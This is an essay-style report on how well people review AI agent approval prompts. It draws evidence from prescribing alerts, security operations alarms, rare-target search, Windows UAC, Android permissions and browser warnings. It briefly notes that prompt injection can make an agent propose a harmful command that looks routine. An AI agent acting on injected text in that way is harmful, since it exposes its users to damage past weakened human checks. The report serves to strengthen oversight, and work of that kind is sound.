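In an experiment by Baysari and colleagues, students who looked at alerts for longer did not respond more accurately. The 127 students, who had no experience of prescribing systems, first entered 60 drug orders, and alerts interrupted 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders with the same 10 alerts. The group that had seen the fewest alerts looked about 50% longer than the others, but all three groups responded correctly to between 86% and 91% of alerts.

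That is mildly reassuring, although the students had all the information they needed on the screen and on their task sheets. However, the odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the right answer was to proceed than when it was to cancel. Nobody told the students whether they were right, and Baysari and colleagues suggest that they learned to value overriding because it got the order finished. Agent users are in much the same position, because approving an action lets the task continue and they often don't find out whether the approval was right.

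Assessing an alert properly can take far longer than any of these times. In *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts*, a pharmacist took an estimated five minutes, including paperwork, to check an alert about duplicate opioid orders against the patient's chart, even when no action was needed. A prescriber who already knows the patient should be quicker, but five minutes is more than 50 times the median for Duke's safety alerts.

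### Does extra effort make people think?

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made it harder to override alerts for drug pairs whose official instructions rule out or strongly discourage combining them. A doctor had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily, then enter it along with a reason. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) analysed a year of these alerts. The researchers merged repeats for the same doctor, patient and drugs, which reduced 1,449 alerts to 170 cases. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases (34.7%) and went ahead in 111 (65.3%).

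Even counting repeats, the log averaged fewer than three alerts a year for each of the hospital's roughly 550 doctors, so the volume of alerts can't explain this rate. Nasuhara and colleagues argue that nobody could have overridden an alert carelessly under this system, so the doctors must have known about the risk. They checked patients' records up to 28 months later and found no harm from the combinations, but with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%.

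Doctors can know about a risk without weighing it. When the system asked for a reason, they nearly always chose "others", which the researchers say may indicate negligence. The system recorded that a pharmacist had issued a password but not whether the pharmacist and doctor had discussed the drugs. Some doctors also clicked "cancel" thinking it would dismiss the alert, found they had cancelled the order, and entered it again.

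The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the password prevented any bad prescriptions. The 65% override rate is lower than at many hospitals, but these alerts were unusually serious. At most, the results suggest that extra effort stops people from proceeding by accident. They give little reason to think it makes people examine the decision. Entering a password for every agent command would also be far more of a burden than entering one a few times a year.

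### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Recent work tries to improve the alerts instead of the clinicians. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes the use of MedAware, a commercial machine-learning system, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

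The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If it were a total, each MedAware alert would have to be about 800 times as likely to change a prescription as an old one. As a rate, it means that a system with a hundredth of the alerts, each eight times as likely to change a prescription, would produce only about 8% as many changes in total. That could still be an improvement if most of the lost changes were trivial, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were. A filter of this kind can evidently find new dangers as well as remove noise. In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, and the existing system would have missed 68.2% of the alerts MedAware raised.

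The rest of the evidence is less mature. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) says it is feasible to build systems that learn which alerts a prescriber tends to ignore, but bases this only on single-site studies. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) reports that HELIOT, a prototype that reads free-text notes about past allergic reactions, beat conventional rules in a test on synthetic patients. A filter that learns from clinicians' past responses may also copy their bad decisions, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). A model that learned from agent users' approvals would have the same weakness, because it could treat many careless approvals as proof that an action was safe.

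More relevant alerts seem to get more attention, even without machine learning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts that warned doctors when a patient's genes affected how the body processes certain painkillers. Doctors overrode only 37% of them, with no upward trend between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had a history with this type of drug, but only about 4% otherwise. Clinicians who override warnings they consider redundant will apparently still act on one that contains new information.

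### How far the comparison with agents goes

Clinicians and agent users are both interrupted often, usually over something that doesn't matter. Both can proceed quickly, and they rarely learn when they should have stopped. The interruptions also come at bad times. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians told interviewers that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason. A developer thinking about a login bug may treat an agent's question about a package the same way.

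The most important difference between clinical alerts and agent approval prompts is who made the decision under review. A prescriber is trained to judge drug orders and usually knows the patient. They normally had a reason for the order before the alert appeared, so overriding the alert reaffirms a human decision. An agent's user may see a command for the first time in the approval prompt, may be unable to read it, and may be the only person who judges it. The same approval rate is therefore more worrying for agents than for prescriptions.

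Some hospital staff are closer to the agent user's position. On ward rounds, a junior doctor often enters an order that a senior colleague chose, and *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* reports that the senior doctors are often unaware of the alerts. At the hospital with the 98% override rate, pharmacists, who largely check orders that other people wrote, saw the most alerts of any group.

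Prescribing alerts are also more selective than agent permission prompts. In the emergency department Yoo and colleagues studied, clinicians saw about 14 alerts for every 100 orders, and an alert appeared only when a rule found a possible problem. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most shell commands whether or not anything looks wrong, so its prompts give the user less information. If uninformative alerts erode attention, agent users should do worse than clinicians.

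Hospitals also have pharmacists and nurses who may catch an error after an override and before the patient takes the drug, whereas an agent's command runs as soon as the user allows it. Prescribing errors are mostly honest mistakes, but an attacker can use prompt injection to get an agent to propose a harmful command that looks routine. Such a command is harder to catch than a dangerous drug pair that the software has already identified.

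## What does security alert research show?

Security analysts routinely deal with attackers who try to look ordinary. Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches computer networks for signs of intrusion. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how these teams work, based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people at seven centres, most of them in Britain.

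Sensors raise an alert when activity on the network matches known signs of attack. A central system combines these alerts with logs from other machines, and raises an alarm when they fit a pattern the analysts have defined. An analyst then triages the alarm, which means deciding whether it needs investigation. They might check which programs were running on a server or whether the activity is still going on. If they can't explain the alarm, they refer it to a senior colleague or to the customer whose network it is. Only a few alarms turn into full investigations.

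In the survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Those who received more than 100,000 worked for large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts. Even if 20 analysts each worked eight hours a day, they would have less than six seconds per alert, so software has to discard or combine most alerts before an analyst sees them.

Real warnings can get lost. In 2013, attackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target. Its new malware detector had flagged the attack, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning off automatic responses is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't want them to trigger actions that disrupt the business.

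### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. One survey respondent similarly estimated that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, but another found real threats in 50 of every 200.

Most of the 99% were what one interviewee called benign triggers. In these cases the sensor detects what it was built to detect, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has chosen to accept it. For example, a sensor may report every outdated copy of Java at a company that knowingly runs many of them. Other alarms are wrong. One customer sold a kind of table called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, and each sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off without missing real attacks.

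Analysts often need information from outside the alarm to tell whether it is benign. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another team saw a surge of unfamiliar traffic that came from a security tool someone had installed without telling them. Agent users have an advantage because they know what they asked for, whereas an outside analyst may not be allowed to see a customer's network diagram.

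Analysts can also be right without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own centre. The employees' decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. Asking agent users to type a reason for each approval might therefore reveal little about how good their decisions are, as with the reasons doctors pick from a menu.

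Security analysts and agent users also have different incentives. Analysts who work for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they feel pressure to report anything suspicious, since a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. An agent user has a reason to approve commands, because refusing one holds up their own work.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate sensor raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, and that a sensor flags 99% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 items, it would produce these results:

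| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 flagged items, 999 are harmless, so about 91% of the alerts are wrong. Expecting alerts from a "99% accurate" sensor to be right 99% of the time is known as the base-rate fallacy. If only 1 in 10,000 items were harmful, about 99% of the alerts would be wrong.

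Catching the one harmful item that the sensor missed would hardly change the proportion of false alarms. To reduce false alarms to half of all alerts, the sensor would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless items, a tenth as many as before. Even without these improvements, the sensor is very useful because it cuts the number of items a person must review by 99% and raises the share that are harmful from 0.1% to 9%, although nobody sees the one harmful item it misses.

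Much recent research uses AI for this kind of filtering. In 2022, only two of Alahmadi and colleagues' 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, and interviewees complained that such tools also raised many false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey from May 2026, covers 119 publications since 2015. It divides the work into filtering out alerts, ranking them, linking related ones and using generative models to add context.

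There is less evidence on how well this works in practice. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, found that researchers usually aim for efficiency, fewer errors and lower costs, but rely too much on proprietary datasets. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how many real attacks a filter discards. People also still do some of the work, since the staff in Moosmann and colleagues' study were still triaging alarms in 2026.

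### An experiment with two false alarm rates

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, tested how false alarms affect the people who review them. They asked 52 volunteers at an American university to act as junior analysts and review alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, had modelled the alarms on real ones from the same university. Some alarms had innocent explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country while its owner is abroad.

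The volunteers had a guide to judging the alarms and decided whether to refer each one to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. No volunteer knew the proportions or learned whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms referred, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms referred, mean | 78% | 69% |
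| Share of referred alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The share of referred alarms that were true (their "precision") fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second. Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate, but most of the fall occurred because the second group had many more false alarms to judge. Based on the study's averages, the first group wrongly referred about 28% of the false alarms it saw and the second group about 23%, so the second group seems to have judged false alarms about as well. If it had judged alarms exactly as the first group did, only about 31% of its referrals would have been true.

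The more informative result is that the second group took 37% longer per alarm, perhaps because they had seen too few true alarms to learn to recognize one. This is evidence against the idea that people always rush when most alarms are false. But the volunteers had nothing else to do, and the session lasted about an hour. At their pace, an analyst could judge about 1,350 alarms in eight hours without a break, though these alarms were much simpler than most real ones.

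The experiment found no statistically significant difference in how many true alarms the two groups caught. It could easily have missed a real difference, since each group had about 25 people and the second group saw only seven true alarms. Layman and Roden also cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people got worse at detecting malicious emails when 99% of the emails were harmless. Detection may suffer only when threats are very rare, as they probably are among agent approval prompts.

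### Why people miss rare targets

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern when people searched for a tool among toys, birds and other objects. They told participants that targets would be rare and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. The miss rate still rose from 10% when half of the images contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. False alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% of the images without a tool.

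Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they report a target. If *H* is the share of targets that a person reports, *F* is the share of non-targets that they wrongly report, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then:

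- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Fleck and Mitroff's group averages give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at both base rates, while the criterion rises from 0.59 to 1.37. This rough calculation suggests that people could tell tools apart equally well but had become more reluctant to say they saw one.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift in criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear difference from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

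Immediate feedback after every answer made the shift larger, probably because it mostly confirmed that there was no target. Agent users get similar feedback, since most approvals have no visible bad effects.

Becoming more reluctant can be rational. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the evidence has to favour harm by more than 999 to 1 before an item is more likely harmful than not. A person who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore approve almost everything. That is a bad policy if one harmful action does as much damage as thousands of needless refusals, but people don't seem to adjust automatically for the difference in damage.

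In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. This last problem probably matters less for a one-line command than for a long script, where the dangerous line could be anywhere.

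Radiologists seem to have the same problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammography specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Fleck and Mitroff had earlier doubted that radiologists would be affected, since they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in a mobile game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the more common forbidden items but only 27% of the rarest. Harmful agent actions also take many forms, from leaked passwords to deleted backups, so a user may almost never see any particular kind.

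### What reduces the misses

Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to correct their previous answer. This group missed 27% of the rare tools before corrections and 10% afterwards. The participants had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong button. A cancel button and a few seconds' delay between approval and execution might let agent users catch similar slips. It wouldn't help people who never saw the danger. Forcing people to slow down has worked less well in other experiments. When Wolfe and colleagues penalised fast answers, miss rates stayed fairly high.

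Many other remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including an eye tracker that shows people which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Having two people search has produced mixed results. Money may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

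The most promising remedy is to make targets less rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners detected more of them, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) notes that a similar burst of targets, with feedback, also raised false alarms in earlier laboratory work. If the remedy works mainly by making people readier to report a target, reviewers will catch more harmful actions but also refuse more harmless ones.

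### Inserted test items

Airports routinely apply this idea through threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. Managers can calculate each screener's catch rate, and screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take more training. Many countries require such a system.

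Becker and colleagues tested whether inserted targets, which can measure detection, also improve it. In their first experiment, students searched 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a target, with or without 50 extra images that all contained one. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary images when they also saw the extra images, without raising more false alarms.

The gain was modest, though, and mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the students caught 78.9% of the kind they saw often in test images, up from 70.5%. Their catch rate for the other kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Test images helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common.

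Evidence from real workplaces is harder to assess. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than those without it, but the performance data are classified. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some artificial images look unrealistic, so screeners may learn to recognise the fakes. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

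Security teams can use test items too. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a security operations center (SOC) to measure how well its analysts identify and investigate them. The researchers evaluated the method by comparing two versions of a SOC that differed in how many irrelevant alerts analysts saw.

An agent company or an employer could do the same with approval prompts. The software could show a fake request with a dangerous command that never runs, as in Anthropic's experiment. It could then record the answer, reveal the test and show the real request. It would also need to record how often people refuse safe requests.

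Writing good test items would be harder. A set of obvious disk-wiping commands would mostly measure, and perhaps train, the ability to spot those commands. Overreach depends on the user's instructions, so a realistic test item would have to fit the task in progress. For example, the agent could ask to delete a shared branch when the user had mentioned only local ones. A language model could draft these items, but someone would have to check that the user wouldn't have wanted the action.

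Measuring one person's catch rate would also take a long time. If someone catches about 14% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, estimating their rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 45 tests. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, with one test per 100 prompts, would need 90 working days to complete them. An employer could estimate a large team's average rate within days by pooling everyone's results, but wouldn't learn which people need help.

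More frequent tests would give faster results and might do more to keep people alert, but each test takes some of the attention it is meant to protect. Becker and colleagues' 50 extra images raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. One test per 100 agent prompts would raise a base rate of 0.1% to only about 1.1%, which is still in the range where people miss many targets.

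## What do consent dialogs and warnings show?

Unlike doctors and security analysts, who review alerts as part of a job they trained for, many people who answer approval prompts have no such training. Neither do ordinary computer users, who for about two decades have had to decide whether a program may install itself, read their contacts or track them online.

The closest predecessor of the approval prompt is User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista in 2007. Most Windows machines (75% in 2008) had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program the owner ran could change anything on the computer. Under Vista, programs ran with limited rights by default. When a program needed more rights, Windows switched to a protected screen, which malware couldn't imitate, and asked the owner to approve.

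In *User Account Control*, Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi reported that people approved 89% of Windows Vista's permission prompts in the original release and 91% after its first major update. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit because there were so many prompts.

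Vista showed few prompts compared with agents. A prompt appeared in about half of all sessions in Vista's first months and in a third after the update, so the approval rate rose slightly even as prompts became rarer. As with Claude Code, the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Vista users, unlike users of agents, had usually started the action themselves, and one complained of being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do".

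Microsoft decided to show fewer prompts. Windows itself caused about 40% of them. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the default setting in Windows 7 stopped prompting owners when they changed Windows settings, but still prompted them when other programs tried to change the system. Microsoft expected users to see 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. The company also redesigned the dialogs, and 83% of participants in a usability test could then explain why one had appeared. Understanding improved a lot, but this doesn't show that people refused more harmful programs.

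Many programs had demanded administrator rights they didn't need, and Vista's prompts gave their developers a reason to stop. This benefit didn't depend on anyone reading the prompts. By August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149.

### How habituation works

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), describe habituation as a form of learning. When someone first sees a warning, their brain builds a mental model of it. The brain unconsciously compares the next warning with this model and, if they match, suppresses its response. The person then relies on memory instead of looking. After a break from warnings, the model fades a little, so part of the response returns. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so it attracts attention again.

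People habituate to warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after the second viewing and kept falling with later ones. An earlier fMRI study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same process with pictures of ordinary software, though the drop was larger for security warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

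Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes at the same time each day for a working week. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 security warnings that appeared four times apiece, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed at each viewing, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

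Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Some attention came back overnight. The study's averages imply that the number of points fell by about 0.76 over a warning's four viewings in a day and rose by 0.37 by the next morning, recovering roughly half the loss. The brain scans showed recovery after each of the first three nights but none after the fourth. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day and across the week, but didn't increase the overnight recovery.

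A person may already know what a familiar warning means and what to do about it, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a mistake. The first experiment also showed participants 260 images a day while they lay in a scanner, conditions people don't normally face. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to find out whether people's decisions got worse too.

### Five warnings a day for three weeks

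In this experiment, 102 students used an app store on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Each day they had to install and rank three apps from a new category. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app with any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. All had passed a quiz on these rules, and they knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many forbidden apps. They believed the store had no connection with the researchers and that its apps might really be dangerous.

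At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw changing designs refused 76%. Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. The researchers used 16 designs and introduced a new set of four every four days so that students wouldn't get used to the variety. Students were also more likely to refuse a forbidden app after a day or more without warnings, although the evidence for this is weaker.

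These students had a much easier job than an agent's user. They saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, 37% of the warnings named a forbidden permission, and they knew exactly what to look for. Neither overload nor a lack of knowledge can explain why their catch rate fell so far. A limit on prompts per hour would not have prevented this, because the decline built up over weeks.

Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the permissions were harmless. Refusing also meant finding another app. But both also applied to students who saw varied warnings, and they stayed more careful. A bigger gap is that the analysis covers only the forbidden apps, so it doesn't show whether varied warnings also made students turn down more safe ones.

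### Dialogs that look alike

People can also habituate to a dialog they have never seen if it resembles ones they have seen. *The Fog of Warnings* combines two field experiments with an fMRI study and reports that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making security warnings look different from notifications, or having people respond to them differently, reduced the effect.

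If an agent uses the same dialog box for every request, the prompt for deleting a database looks like the prompt for listing a folder, and each harmless approval makes a dangerous request easier to overlook.

*Trained to accept?*, a 2010 field experiment, suggests that people bring such habits from other software. Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 versions. The more closely the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people blindly accepted it, presumably because years of installing software had taught them that they must accept to continue. Polite wording and button labels that made clear the choice was voluntary lowered the rate of consent, seemingly because they made some people stop and decide.

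Small details of a dialog can also steer people towards "yes". Websites in the European Union must ask visitors before using cookies, small files that can track people, for specific purposes. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested three versions of such a request on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. An approval prompt with "allow" already selected could well have the same effect.

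Regulators have started looking for ways to reduce the number of consent requests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people refuse cookies with one click, making websites wait six months before asking again, and allowing browsers to pass on a person's choice automatically. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments to become law. Letting people decide once, in advance, would spare them most cookie banners, although users are often reluctant to set such firm rules for AI agents.

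### Permissions that few people understood

Paying attention to a request helps little if the person can't understand it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then showed users on the last page before they installed an app. They could accept the whole list or cancel.

Among 308 Android users who answered an online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. When the researchers watched 24 people install apps on their own phones, only 4 looked at the permissions, and 10 didn't know that the page listed any. Three of the others said they used to look but had stopped. One woman used to worry when apps requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

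The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three right, and on average people answered 21% of the questions correctly. A partly correct answer counted as wrong, but some of the misunderstandings were serious. For example, Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew what it did.

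People who said they looked at permissions scored only 30%, compared with 19% for those who didn't. A developer should understand a shell command better than a phone owner understood the permission "Read phone state and identity". But people increasingly use agents for work they couldn't do themselves, and they will often understand what they are approving no better than the phone owner did.

Five of the 25 people in the lab study could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions. Most participants relied instead on other users' reviews, which sometimes discussed whether an app really needed what it asked for, but an agent's user has no such reviews to consult.

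### Warnings that people heeded

Browser warnings are the best evidence that people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Some warned of malware or of phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away passwords. Others appeared when the browser couldn't verify a website's security certificate, which proves the site's identity.

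| Share of warnings that people clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. This is far better than the record of approval prompts, and several features of the warnings help explain the difference.

The browser warnings were rare. Chrome browsers that showed any malware warnings showed about three each over five weeks. The warnings also appeared only when something looked wrong, and the malware and phishing warnings were almost always right. The safe choice was the default. The warning filled the page and had a clear button for leaving, while anyone who wanted to continue had to find a less prominent link. People who turned back could usually get what they wanted from another website.

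Rarity alone doesn't make people heed warnings. Affected Chrome browsers showed only about four certificate warnings each over the same period, yet people clicked through 70% of them. These warnings were much less reliable. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered false warnings because they were set up incorrectly.

The gap between Chrome and Firefox is harder to explain. Firefox's certificate warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which may have put people off. But some of the gap comes from how the browsers worked. Chrome didn't let people bypass certificate errors on some important websites, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat a warning for a website someone had already chosen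 to visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty website and clicked through to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Design does affect whether people heed warnings, though. Google later changed Chrome's certificate warning so that its layout and colours favoured the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. For agents, a design that pushes people towards "refuse" would also raise the false refusal rate, because most of an agent's actions are wanted, whereas nearly everyone should turn back from a malware site.

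Even in browsers, people clicked through the most common warnings faster and more often. The most common certificate error in Chrome caused 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates caused another 18%, and people clicked through 57% of those. Across all certificate warnings, people who clicked through decided faster than people who turned back. Almost half of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds.

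Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows. People who used the most experimental version of Chrome clicked through 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% for those on the standard version. Some comparisons didn't follow this pattern, and experts may sometimes have had good reasons to continue. Still, we shouldn't assume that developers take prompts more seriously than other people.

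The browser data also show that lab studies can exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. In earlier lab studies, between 55% and 80% of people clicked through certificate warnings much like Firefox's, and in one of them over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them. In another experiment, 53% of participants continued to a bank's website despite a warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. These results make it more likely that the test setting also lowered the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

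### Making people look before they click

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to make people notice the one line in a dialog that mattered. They paid people to review online games, one of which seemed to need a Microsoft plugin. The dialog gave the publisher as "Microsoft" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

With an ordinary dialog, the fake publisher name made almost no difference. People refused the suspicious plugin 39% of the time and the genuine one 37% of the time. Another version moved a yellow highlight towards the publisher's name and disabled the install button for five seconds. With that version, people refused the suspicious plugin 69% of the time and the genuine one 40% of the time. The catch rate rose by 30 percentage points, while the false refusal rate rose by only about 4. Making people type the publisher's name worked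 about equally well.

More delay didn't bring more benefit. In a second experiment, on file-access requests, doubling the wait to ten seconds made people refuse both harmless and harmful requests more often. Only 7 of 30 people approved a harmless request when they had to retype it, compared with 47 of 82 who saw the ordinary dialog. Extra clicks seem to achieve even less than waiting. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and Akhawe and Felt found that about 85% of those who reached the last click made it. They suggest that people make one decision and then take whatever steps are needed to carry it out.

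A new design may work only because it is new, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested what happened after heavy repetition. Participants spent several minutes dismissing the same dialog as many times as they could. Then a line in the dialog that had not mattered until then changed to an instruction to click "No". With the ordinary dialog, 14% of participants followed the instruction the first time, and 61% never did. Bright yellow text on a black background, which had worked well in the plugin experiment, did no better here (15%). With designs that forced people to wait or to interact with the text, between 43% and 73% noticed the change at once, and retyping the line worked best.

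A 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, compared people who had seen the dialog many times with those who had seen it only a few times. When nothing in the dialog drew attention to the change, repetition cut the share who noticed it to a third. Some of the attention-grabbing designs also lost part of their effect, but the two that didn't both made people interact with the text that changed.

Retyping looks more promising than the daily password at Hokkaido University Hospital, perhaps because a doctor could enter the password without thinking about the drugs, but it is hard to type a name without reading it. An agent could similarly ask the user to type a database's name before deleting it.

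Such a step would help only with dangers visible in the text. Typing `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't show a person what the script does. The participants had to notice an instruction and obey it, not work out whether a command was safe, and the experiments lasted minutes rather than weeks. Retyping is also too slow for every prompt, so it would be practical only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

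## How many actions can one person meaningfully approve?

No study has measured how many agent actions a person can judge well in a working day, but existing experiments allow a rough estimate based on how long one real decision takes. The most useful figures come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about agents' requests, using four approval prompts.

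### Harm that builds up over several steps

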